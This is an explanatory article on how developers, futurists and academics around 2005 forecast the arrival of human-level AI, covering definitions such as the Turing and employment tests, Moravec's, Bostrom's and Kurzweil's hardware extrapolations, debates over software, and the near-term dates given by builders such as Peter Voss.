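# Forecasts of human-level AI made around 2005: how developers and other experts reached their dates, and how the dates fared

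## What did "human-level AI" mean in 2005, and what could AI do then?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can do. People have been predicting its arrival since the field of AI began in 1956, and their predictions from about 2004 to 2009 varied widely. A few small teams trying to build such a machine expected to succeed within about ten years. Futurists who projected the growth of computer hardware, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, named dates near 2030. Most academics who answered a poll at the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006 chose "more than 50 years" or "never".

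The dates varied partly because forecasters disagreed about how hard the problem was, and partly because they had not agreed on what a machine would have to do to count as human-level AI, so they were predicting different things.

### Narrow and general AI

Almost all the AI of 2005 was narrow, meaning that each system did one kind of task. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Adams, Arel and colleagues point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. A general system would learn the new problem itself, as a chess player can learn bridge or bookkeeping. The founders of the field had wanted to build general systems, but most of their successors settled for narrow ones, which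 were easier to build and often useful.

The label "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, came from people who wanted to go back to the original goal. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who were building a general AI at a small company, were editing a book about projects like their own. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title was "Real AI". He knew this would cause trouble because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", seemed unfair because it implied that all other AI, including Deep Blue, was weak. Philosophers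 also already used the term for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates it to 2007. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before either editor, in a 1997 paper about the military dangers of new technology. Goertzel heard of this earlier use only some years after his own book was published.

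### What would count as success

The oldest criterion was the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the common version, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless" to discuss. The rules vary, and five minutes with a casual judge is a much easier test than two hours with an expert. Some AI researchers had come to reject the test altogether. Hayes, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that passing it was not a sensible goal for the field. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, listed critics' complaints, including that the test had too much to do with language and too little with the physical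 world. He also noted the paradox that these complaints led critics to call for even harder tests.

A second criterion comes from the proposal for the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Its organisers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The poll at the 2006 anniversary conference used similar words. This criterion was the most demanding in use and also the least definite. The organisers were stating what they thought possible, and they gave no list of aspects to check a machine against.

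Other forecasters used functional equivalence to the brain as their standard, meaning that a machine does what a brain does, by whatever mechanism. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined advanced AGI partly in this way, as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human almost anywhere in industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to copy the brain's design or be conscious. His definition requires both brain-level complexity and speed and the ability to do human work, but a system could easily have one without the other. A computer might match the brain's speed but lack the software to do anything of interest, or a clever program might do an analyst's job on a much slower machine. Gubrud thought AI would probably develop in unexpected forms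 and bypass human equivalence.

*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article by Nils Nilsson, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Nilsson was a Stanford computer scientist who had directed work on Shakey, an early mobile robot. Machines pass his test when they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. He illustrated the test with a sample of 22 occupations from a national job listing, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, marriage and family counselor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

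Nilsson's test has the advantage of being a scale, so two people could agree that machines are a third of the way there. But Nilsson was inconsistent about the endpoint. The abstract of his article, which Adams and colleagues quote, refers to automating "most" of the tasks that people do for pay, while his reply to imagined objectors defends automating all of them. He also wanted researchers to build general systems that could be taught any job, but his test counts only the jobs that machines can do, so many separate narrow programs could raise the score without any of them being general.

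A hypothetical program that appears in 2029 illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. It runs on a server and communicates only through text. It converses so well that expert judges cannot tell it from a person, and it writes software, proofreads and drafts contracts. Its makers fixed its knowledge when they built it, so it cannot learn a trade from a month of practice. Its computer is a tenth as fast as the usual estimate for the human brain.

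If a program passed the Turing test in 2029, anyone who had predicted that date for it would be right. The program would get only part of the way on Nilsson's scale, because at least eight of his 22 jobs need hands and several others, such as security guard, need somebody on site. It would fail the 1956 standard, which covers every aspect of learning. It would also be slower than the brain, though that probably wouldn't matter to anyone who cared about function. Forecasts of 2029 and 2070 could therefore both be correct, because they could refer to different machines.

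Researchers have still not agreed on a criterion for human-level AI. In September 2026 executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said AGI had arrived, without defining it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded that there was "no generally accepted empirical test" for AGI, and listed Turing's and Nilsson's tests among many candidates.

### The state of the field

The showpiece of AI in 2005 was a driverless Volkswagen from Stanford. That October it drove 132 miles through the Mojave Desert to win the Grand Challenge, a race held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit*, a summary of his talk for the 2006 anniversary conference, compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain and counted the drive among the really hard stretches that climbers had completed. The philosopher James Moor noted in his report on the meeting, *The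 Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), that robots were also vacuuming homes and travelling across Mars. But robots had very little common sense about their surroundings. Buchanan (2005), in *A (Very) Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a moving robot that cannot tell a stairwell from a shadow.

Machine translation had become usable. Peter Norvig told the 2006 conference that a system could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. The system used statistics from large quantities of text to learn which words and phrases tend to correspond, so nobody had to write down the grammar.

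This success was relevant to the field's main dispute, which was whether to base AI on logic or probability. The older approach was to give a machine facts and rules in a logical language and have it deduce what followed. John McCarthy, who had led the 1956 project and coined the term "artificial intelligence", still favoured it. David Mumford argued that methods based on probability had been gradually displacing "brittle" logic for fifty years, and Eugene Charniak said statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". A related dispute was whether AI should imitate human thinking. Pat Langley maintained that the field would have to return to psychology to reach human level, while Norvig was happy to use huge amounts of web data in ways no human would.

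Neural networks, programs made of many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, had a small part in AI around 2005. They learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between units. Marvin Minsky had worked on them before 1956 and dropped them, and funding nearly vanished after he and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple networks. In 2006 Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton, described more powerful networks to the conference, but Moor's report mentions them only as part of the continuing debate about how useful they might be. Nilsson's summary named neural networks among the early "base camps" but left them out of its long list of newer tools. Neural networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems, so anyone who tried in 2005 to judge the pace of progress from the leading methods was mostly looking at the wrong ones.

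The field had no general theory of intelligence or learning from which to estimate how much work remained, and fewer researchers were looking for one than an outsider might expect. Nilsson compared AI researchers to climbers who "detoured into green valleys" because they had found their techniques so useful for problems in biology, business and defense.

### Who made the forecasts, and in what form

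The people still pursuing general AI included developers, who worked on projects with that stated aim, such as Novamente and Adaptive AI. Goertzel and Pennachin, the editors of *Artificial General Intelligence*, were also the chief architects of Novamente's system, so they were writing about their own work when they discussed the prospects for AGI. Academic AI researchers worked on projects that did not aim directly at a general system. Futurists forecast technology broadly and were not building general AI.

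These groups overlap. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, found that 18 of the 65 individual predictions in one collection came from a fairly close-knit set of futurists. They had gathered on a few mailing lists from the 1990s onward or kept in regular touch with people who did, and some of them wanted to build general AI. Because these forecasters talked to each other, their predictions are a good deal weaker as evidence than 18 independent ones would be.

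Forecasts also differed in form. The simplest form was a single year. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. A single year is easy to check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Someone who names 2029 may think 2022 or 2045 almost as likely.

A probability distribution spreads a forecaster's belief over many dates, such as a 10% chance by 2015, 50% by 2040, and 20% that it never happens. Few people around 2005 gave a full distribution. McCarthy gave one point on such a distribution when he told the 2006 conference that human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. More often forecasters gave a range. In 1959 Good had estimated "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. McCarthy's estimate in 1977 was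 "five to 500 years", a range so wide that hardly any outcome could contradict it.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, as when a developer promises human-level AI in ten years given full funding. This is a reasonable way to talk about a project, but most projects get less money than they ask for, so a bad estimate can go untested indefinitely. Some conditions are also much harder to meet than others. McCarthy attached one to his 500-year range, saying AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Money could buy the second item, but the Einsteins had to come first.

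### Why academics were wary of dates

Academics in 2005 had long heard about failed AI predictions. The best known were by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field. In a 1957 talk he said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

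Muehlhauser argues that people read too much into this last sentence. Simon went on to say that humans would keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning those where machines outdid them by the least. He named rough manual work and face-to-face services, which would cover a fair part of Nilsson's list. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take over all work by 1980. But the sentence itself is about what machines would be technically able to do, and he was wrong about that.

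Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come in the medium term. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, narrow programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions. Even then, senior researchers were telling colleagues to be careful, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations ran too high. In 2006, McCarthy looked back on the hopes of fifty years before and said that "AI is harder than we thought".

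Yet the early field was less optimistic than this history suggests. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He published the results in 1973. Only 27% said within 20 years, although in 1972 Simon's deadline was only eight years away. Another 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

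The poll came at the end of the optimistic period, so some respondents may have been more hopeful a decade earlier. Michie also does not seem to have asked how confident they were. But it is the only survey of its kind from those years, and the next one Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005.

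## How did forecasters turn computer hardware into a date?

The futurists who named dates near 2030 estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, worked out when a computer that fast would be cheap, and added some years for the software. This method, called hardware extrapolation, appealed to people because computing power per dollar had grown for a century and they could plot it, whereas progress in software was much harder to measure.

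### The calculation

The hardware part of the forecast needs three numbers:

- R, the brain estimate, in operations per second
- C, the operations per second that $1,000 buys in 2005
- D, the doubling time, meaning the number of years it takes for the amount of computing that $1,000 buys to double

If the trend continues, $1,000 buys as much computing as a brain does in

year = 2005 + D × log₂(R/C)

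R/C is how many times faster the cheap computer has to become, and the logarithm converts that into a number of doublings. A computer that has to become a million times faster needs about 20 doublings, because 20 doublings multiply its speed by slightly more than a million. This takes 20 years at one doubling a year, and 40 years at one every two years.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the choice of $1,000 in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The largest supercomputers of the time cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought they were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and expected their successors to exceed it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to do what any human can do when it could run physical simulations instead. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic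 sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was about machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Unlike Moravec, Bostrom based his hardware dates on the fastest supercomputers, so his dates are earlier, though he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to those computers.

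Forecasters disagreed about the doubling time, partly because people used "Moore's law" to mean different things. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Neither statement was about speed or price. Bostrom proposed applying the name to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, the quantity used in the formula. Moravec had plotted this for machines built since 1900 and found that it doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also used a doubling time of about one year. He added that growth would keep speeding up, because cheaper computing attracts more money for improving it.

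The forecasts depended on whether the hardware trend would last for decades. Moravec pointed out that engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, they warned that these were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them, and that chips would soon produce too much heat. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths and better heat sinks, and progress sped up. Kurzweil observed that computing had gone from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, with a new technology replacing each one that reached its limit. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. After that, forecasters would have to consider what was physically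 feasible, which would not give them a date.

### How fast is a brain?

Brains do not execute instructions, so nobody can directly count their operations per second. Moravec therefore started with a part of the nervous system whose job he knew how to program. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, about ten times per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

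Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good at chess, so the estimate was consistent with their results if Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. Moravec thought this plausible but gave no separate evidence for it. A brain estimate ten times higher would have required an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which is also hard to rule out.

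Moravec's estimate had risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

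10¹⁴ instructions per second is about 1,000 per second for each neuron. Moravec said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

Bostrom used 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower figure and based his upper one on an estimate of the signals in the brain. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, about 100 signals per second along each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second, treating a bit as roughly one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because many neurons seem to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.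 He expected the retina to be, if anything, less wasteful than the rest of the brain, since detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has presumably optimised well.

In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom added a much higher figure from Blue Brain, a new Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail. He calculated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. (Scaling up from the project's computer to the 10¹¹ neurons he had assumed in 1997 would actually give about 2 × 10²⁰.)

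Kurzweil made a similar distinction between reproducing what a region of the brain does and simulating its cells. He had three estimates of the computing needed for the first:

- Moravec's retina calculation gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a human does takes 10¹¹. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain needs around 10¹⁴.
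- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed about 10⁸. This is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons.

To be conservative, he then used 10¹⁶, which is 10 to 100 times the other estimates. This is the most quoted brain estimate of the period.

Reproducing a particular person's memories and personality would take more computation, because it might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. Kurzweil assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Each connection can act about 200 times per second, which makes roughly 10¹⁶ events per second. Models of single neurons suggested about 1,000 calculations per event, so the total is 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He regarded this as an upper bound.

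Kurzweil thought the rough agreement between his three functional estimates supported all of them. The estimates came from different people studying different parts of the brain, but each assumes that the parts people could imitate in 2005, which handle sight, hearing and movement, need about as much computing for their size as the parts that plan and reason. If planning and reasoning take far more, all three estimates are too low, even though they agree. Moravec himself thought scaling up from the retina was risky.

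It is also unclear what it means for a computer to equal a brain. A later study for Open Philanthropy grouped the possible meanings into four categories and found problems with each. Its author settled for the looser question of how much computing would be enough in principle to perform the brain's tasks.

### What dates the formula gives

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that personal computers provided more than 10⁹ calculations per second. If C is 10¹⁰, a round and rather generous figure, the formula gives these years:

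| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec; Bostrom's lower figure) | 2018 | 2025 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, functional simulation) | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, detailed copy) | 2035 | 2050 | 2065 |

In one entry, for example, the increase from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ is a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings. Starting in 2005, that many doublings would take until 2025 at one a year, or until 2045 at one every two years.

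The doubling time has the most influence on the date. Lengthening it from one year to two doubles the wait, whatever the brain estimate is. A tenfold error in R or C moves the date by only 3.3 years if computing doubles yearly, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. With yearly doubling, the brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of a million to delay the date by 20 years. Changing the doubling time from one year to two also adds 20 years to the date based on Kurzweil's functional estimate, and Moravec's graph contains both rates.

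Kurzweil stressed that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would matter little. He calculated that if the estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity (his name for a later and larger transformation) would come only about eight years later. If it was too low by a factor of a billion, the delay would be about 21 years. With steady yearly doubling, the delays would be 10 and 30 years; his were shorter because he expected growth to accelerate. His confidence therefore depended on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at least as fast as before for several decades.

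His own chart reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025, the same year as in the table. He then brought the date forward to about 2020, for two reasons. Specialised chips, like those that generate images in video games, could do repetitive work up to a thousand times more cheaply, and he thought much of the brain's work was repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. He also thought that at least 99% of the internet's computing capacity was idle and could be used.

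These ideas are reasonable, but they are about using hardware more cleverly and are unrelated to the long price trend. Nobody had shown that a simulated brain would run well on such chips or on millions of scattered home computers.

Bostrom's estimate for supercomputers gave earlier years. The fastest machine in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, he expected the best machines to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

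Memory seemed unlikely to cause much extra delay. Kurzweil estimated that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. He supposed this was 1% of everything a person knows and that each chunk takes about a million bits to store. The total is 10¹³ bits, and he expected that much memory to cost $1,000 by around 2018.

### How long would the software take?

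Hardware alone was not enough, so each forecaster also had to make an assumption about software. The most optimistic was that software would follow hardware more or less automatically.

Moravec had some evidence for this. He argued that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS could follow complicated grey patches, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, but programmers had to build the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

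He also used this to explain the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec says that computing became cheaper in those years but research budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The machines available for AI stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout, a level Moravec equated with an insect. If he was right, the field's record of failure was weak evidence about its future, because nobody had yet tried to build human-level AI on adequate hardware.

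Even so, Moravec allowed some twenty years or more after the hardware became cheap for everything else human-level machines would need. He expected suitable computers in the 2020s, or by about 2030 in his 2004 account, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots running 10¹⁴ instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Bostrom thought the software might be ready before the hardware. He expected programmers to copy the brain's basic principles, and his "wild guess" in 1997 was that neuroscientists would know enough of them in about 15 years. One reason was that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems fairly general-purpose. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. If one piece of cortex can learn such different jobs, programmers may only have to copy a few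 learning rules and a suitable starting structure, instead of designing each mental ability separately. Bostrom acknowledged that the plan could fail if the brain depends on a huge amount of inborn wiring.

Other forecasters allowed more time between the arrival of the hardware and AI. The *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, includes a 1988 article by Waltz. He expected brain-level hardware in 2017 and said AI might take another twenty years after that.

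The allowances for software therefore ranged from nothing to more than two decades, about as wide a range as the doubling time produces. Forecasters mostly had to guess at these allowances, whereas they had a century of data on the doubling time.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, and his criterion was the Turing test. He meant a demanding version, in which a committee of experts questions the machine on a wide range of topics, and he believed no set of tricks could pass it without fully human intelligence. His argument, as he gives it in *The Singularity Is Near* and in *A singularity q + a* (2005), has four steps:

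1. A machine needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what all the regions of the brain do.
2. Supercomputers will reach this speed around 2010, and $1,000 will buy it by about 2020.
3. Brain scanners improve exponentially, so by the mid-2020s scientists will have effective models of the whole brain.
4. Engineers will use these models to build software with human abilities, and a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

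The first two steps are the calculation described above. The third is a forecast about neuroscience, and it determines the date because the hardware would already exist by 2020. Kurzweil wrote that the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware, which alone moves the date from 2020 to 2030. He expected engineers to learn the brain's methods and add them to the techniques AI researchers already had, not to copy one person's brain into a computer.

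His evidence for the third step was that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that scientists had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs the argument premise by premise, he suggested that software would develop fast but never compared its pace with hardware's or measured it in years. Readers can check his calculation from 10¹⁶ to 2025, but he gave no similar calculation for "mid-2020s".

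Kurzweil's 2029 date also predated the book. He said in 2006 that he had already held that view at a conference about his previous book, published in 1999, and he had a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. New data on chips and brains had not changed the date, so he was at least partly using the 2005 figures to defend a conclusion he had already reached.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

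Kurzweil's other well-known date, 2045, is for the Singularity, which he defined as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". It therefore concerns civilisation as a whole, and it falls well after his date for the first human-level machine. He arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing power of machines with that of all human brains.

He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expected the world's annual spending on computing, which was more than $100 billion in 2005, to reach $1 trillion by 2030. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, the hardware made in one year would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, or up to 10²⁹ with specialised chips and idle internet capacity.

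The combined capacity of all human brains is also about 10²⁶, assuming 10¹⁰ people and 10¹⁶ per brain. So in the early 2030s the world would add as much computing power each year as all human brains have together. Kurzweil thought machines would also use it better, because they can share what they learn and always run at full capacity. But he did not think this increase in intelligence was large enough to count as the Singularity.

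Ray Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the computers produced in a year would together perform 10³⁵. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined, so he set the date of the Singularity at 2045.

AI Impacts found several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compared the total stock of human brains with the hardware produced in a year, when he should have counted all the machines in use. This probably makes little difference, because computers last only a few years, so the two hardware totals would be similar. He also listed some advantages that machines have over people, but these do not show that machines are better overall.

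The choice of threshold matters more. It is unclear why the transformation should wait until machines outdo humanity by a factor of a billion. Adding enough computing power each year to match all human brains, as projected for the early 2030s, already sounds disruptive enough. AI Impacts suggested that a billion might make some sense as an upper bound, by which point something dramatic should already have happened. That would make 2045 the latest date for the transformation, although Kurzweil presented it as the date when the transformation would happen.

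The argument also requires much faster growth than a doubling every year. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years means a doubling roughly every five months. Counting the specialised chips and idle computers from the start raises the first figure to 10²⁰, but that still means a doubling about every eight months. If computing power per dollar doubled every year from 10¹⁰ in 2005, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2058, and with two-year doubling it would take until about 2111. An admiring review on the website Fourmilab in October 2005 described Kurzweil's assumption as growth in which "the exponent is itself growing exponentially". The 2045 forecast depends on this assumption, but the 2029 forecast does not, because yearly doubling gets to 10¹⁶ by 2025.

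### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom's later caution

Two older forecasts based on hardware gave earlier dates than Kurzweil's. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on AI risk, calculated that a singularity would come in 2021. AI Impacts notes that Yudkowsky combined the hardware trend with a simple model in which computers help to improve computers. Such feedback progressively shortens the doubling time, the number to which the forecast is most sensitive.

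Bostrom moved in the other direction. In the abstract of his 1997 paper, he said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, and readers often took this as a prediction. In March 2008 he added a note saying that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

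He hadn't withdrawn any of his calculations. They showed when adequate hardware would probably exist, but a person could accept them and still doubt that anyone would know how to use it.

### The objection that software was the real problem

By 2005 the argument had shifted from hardware toward software. Kurzweil said that his hardware forecast had been controversial in 1999 but was now mainstream among informed observers, and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms. In October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, which was the lowest. Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. That made the question of software harder to put off, though it did not refute Moravec, who had predicted that nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate a person.

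Moravec had been hearing the objection since the 1970s from his adviser, John McCarthy. As Moravec recalls, McCarthy held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, the date depends on when somebody has the right ideas, not on when cheap computers match the brain. There is no known trend, like the regular doubling of computer power, for predicting when those ideas will come.

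David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, debated Kurzweil at MIT in 2006. He thought AI researchers were taking the wrong approach. He said human thought runs along a continuum from focused analysis, when a person is wide awake, to loose association on the edge of sleep, and that emotion becomes more important as a person gets sleepier. He believed software could simulate this whole range, but that researchers weren't trying to do so. He thought they also had to understand the body, not just the brain, because people feel emotions partly through their bodies.

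His most direct challenge to the forecasts was that models of the brain could keep getting "better and better", as he agreed they were, without reaching "any arbitrary goal". Whether they reached it depended on whether researchers had understood the problem and chosen the right route. He also disputed that hardware like the brain's, with trillions of parts working at once, would make a fundamental difference. One old PC could run the same program as a trillion processors, only more slowly, so adding hardware would increase speed without supplying a missing idea.

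Much of the debate was about consciousness, which Gelernter thought nobody could create with software. He reasoned that he could carry out any program's instructions by hand, and he could not see how doing so would create a new conscious mind. This argument has little bearing on when machines will be able to do human intellectual work. Gelernter accepted that software might produce "powerful unconscious intelligence", which would count as human-level AI by most of the criteria in use.

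Kurzweil replied that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too. The resolution of brain scans and the amount of data on the brain were each doubling every year, and scientists were turning the data into working models. He expected models of all the brain's regions within 20 years. He said people underestimated such progress because exponential growth is hard to notice at first. He gave the example of the human genome project, which by his account was only 1% finished at the halfway point but was still completed on time. The arithmetic is right, since seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%.

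Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design could not be hopelessly complicated, because it has to fit into the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to 30 to 50 million. He had made the same argument that July in a talk to AI researchers on why they could be confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. Chao and Aggarwal's notes on the meeting, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), give his range as 30 to 100 million bytes. The notes also record his view that models often become simpler at a higher level. An engineer can describe what a circuit does without describing the physics of every transistor, and Kurzweil expected the same to be true of brain regions.

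To show that brain research was already useful, Kurzweil told the MIT audience that models of the early stages of human hearing had greatly improved speech recognition. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio had doubted that studying the visual cortex would similarly improve machine vision, but according to Kurzweil he had since changed his mind.

These replies answer part of the objection. The size of the genome is a good reason to think that the brain's design is finite and manageable, although even a short set of instructions can take a long time to work out, and these need a living body to carry them out. The comparison with the genome project is weaker. Geneticists knew how many letters they had to read, so they could tell what percentage they had finished, but nobody knew how much there was to understand about the brain, or whether doubling a scan's resolution doubled understanding. AI Impacts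 considered this the main disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, and thought that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of how that progress helps AI. Gelernter had no such measure either, so although his argument gives a reason to distrust 2029, it does not favour any other year.

The disagreement also affected what people expected to happen after human-level AI arrived. If software kept pace with hardware, the first human-level machines would be expensive and people would have time to get used to them. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* raised the other possibility, that somebody would discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run a human mind was already "cheap and plentiful". In that case there could soon be a great many such machines.

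## What dates did the people building general AI give, and how did they reach them?

Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel each ran a small company that was trying to build general AI, and both gave dates well before Kurzweil's or Moravec's. They thought they already had a design that would work, so they estimated how long a team would need to build it rather than when a cheap computer would match the brain. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, expected it in about 2025 and relied much more on the growth of computing.

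### Voss: nothing left to invent

Voss, the founder of Adaptive AI, gave a lecture in Florida on 10 December 2005, at a meeting about the law of "transhuman persons". He published it as *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (2006). Voss told the audience that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, which means before the end of 2015. His own company projected three to six years, or between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011. He attached no condition to either date. He argued that the pieces of the puzzle were already available and that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented."

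Voss used "AGI" to mean a machine with "human-level learning and understanding". It would acquire its knowledge and skills by learning, whereas programmers had to put them into ordinary AI. His threshold was what educators call "ready to learn", the point at which a pupil knows enough to "hit the books" without a teacher. This standard differs from Turing's and Nilsson's. A bright fifteen-year-old meets it but couldn't do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

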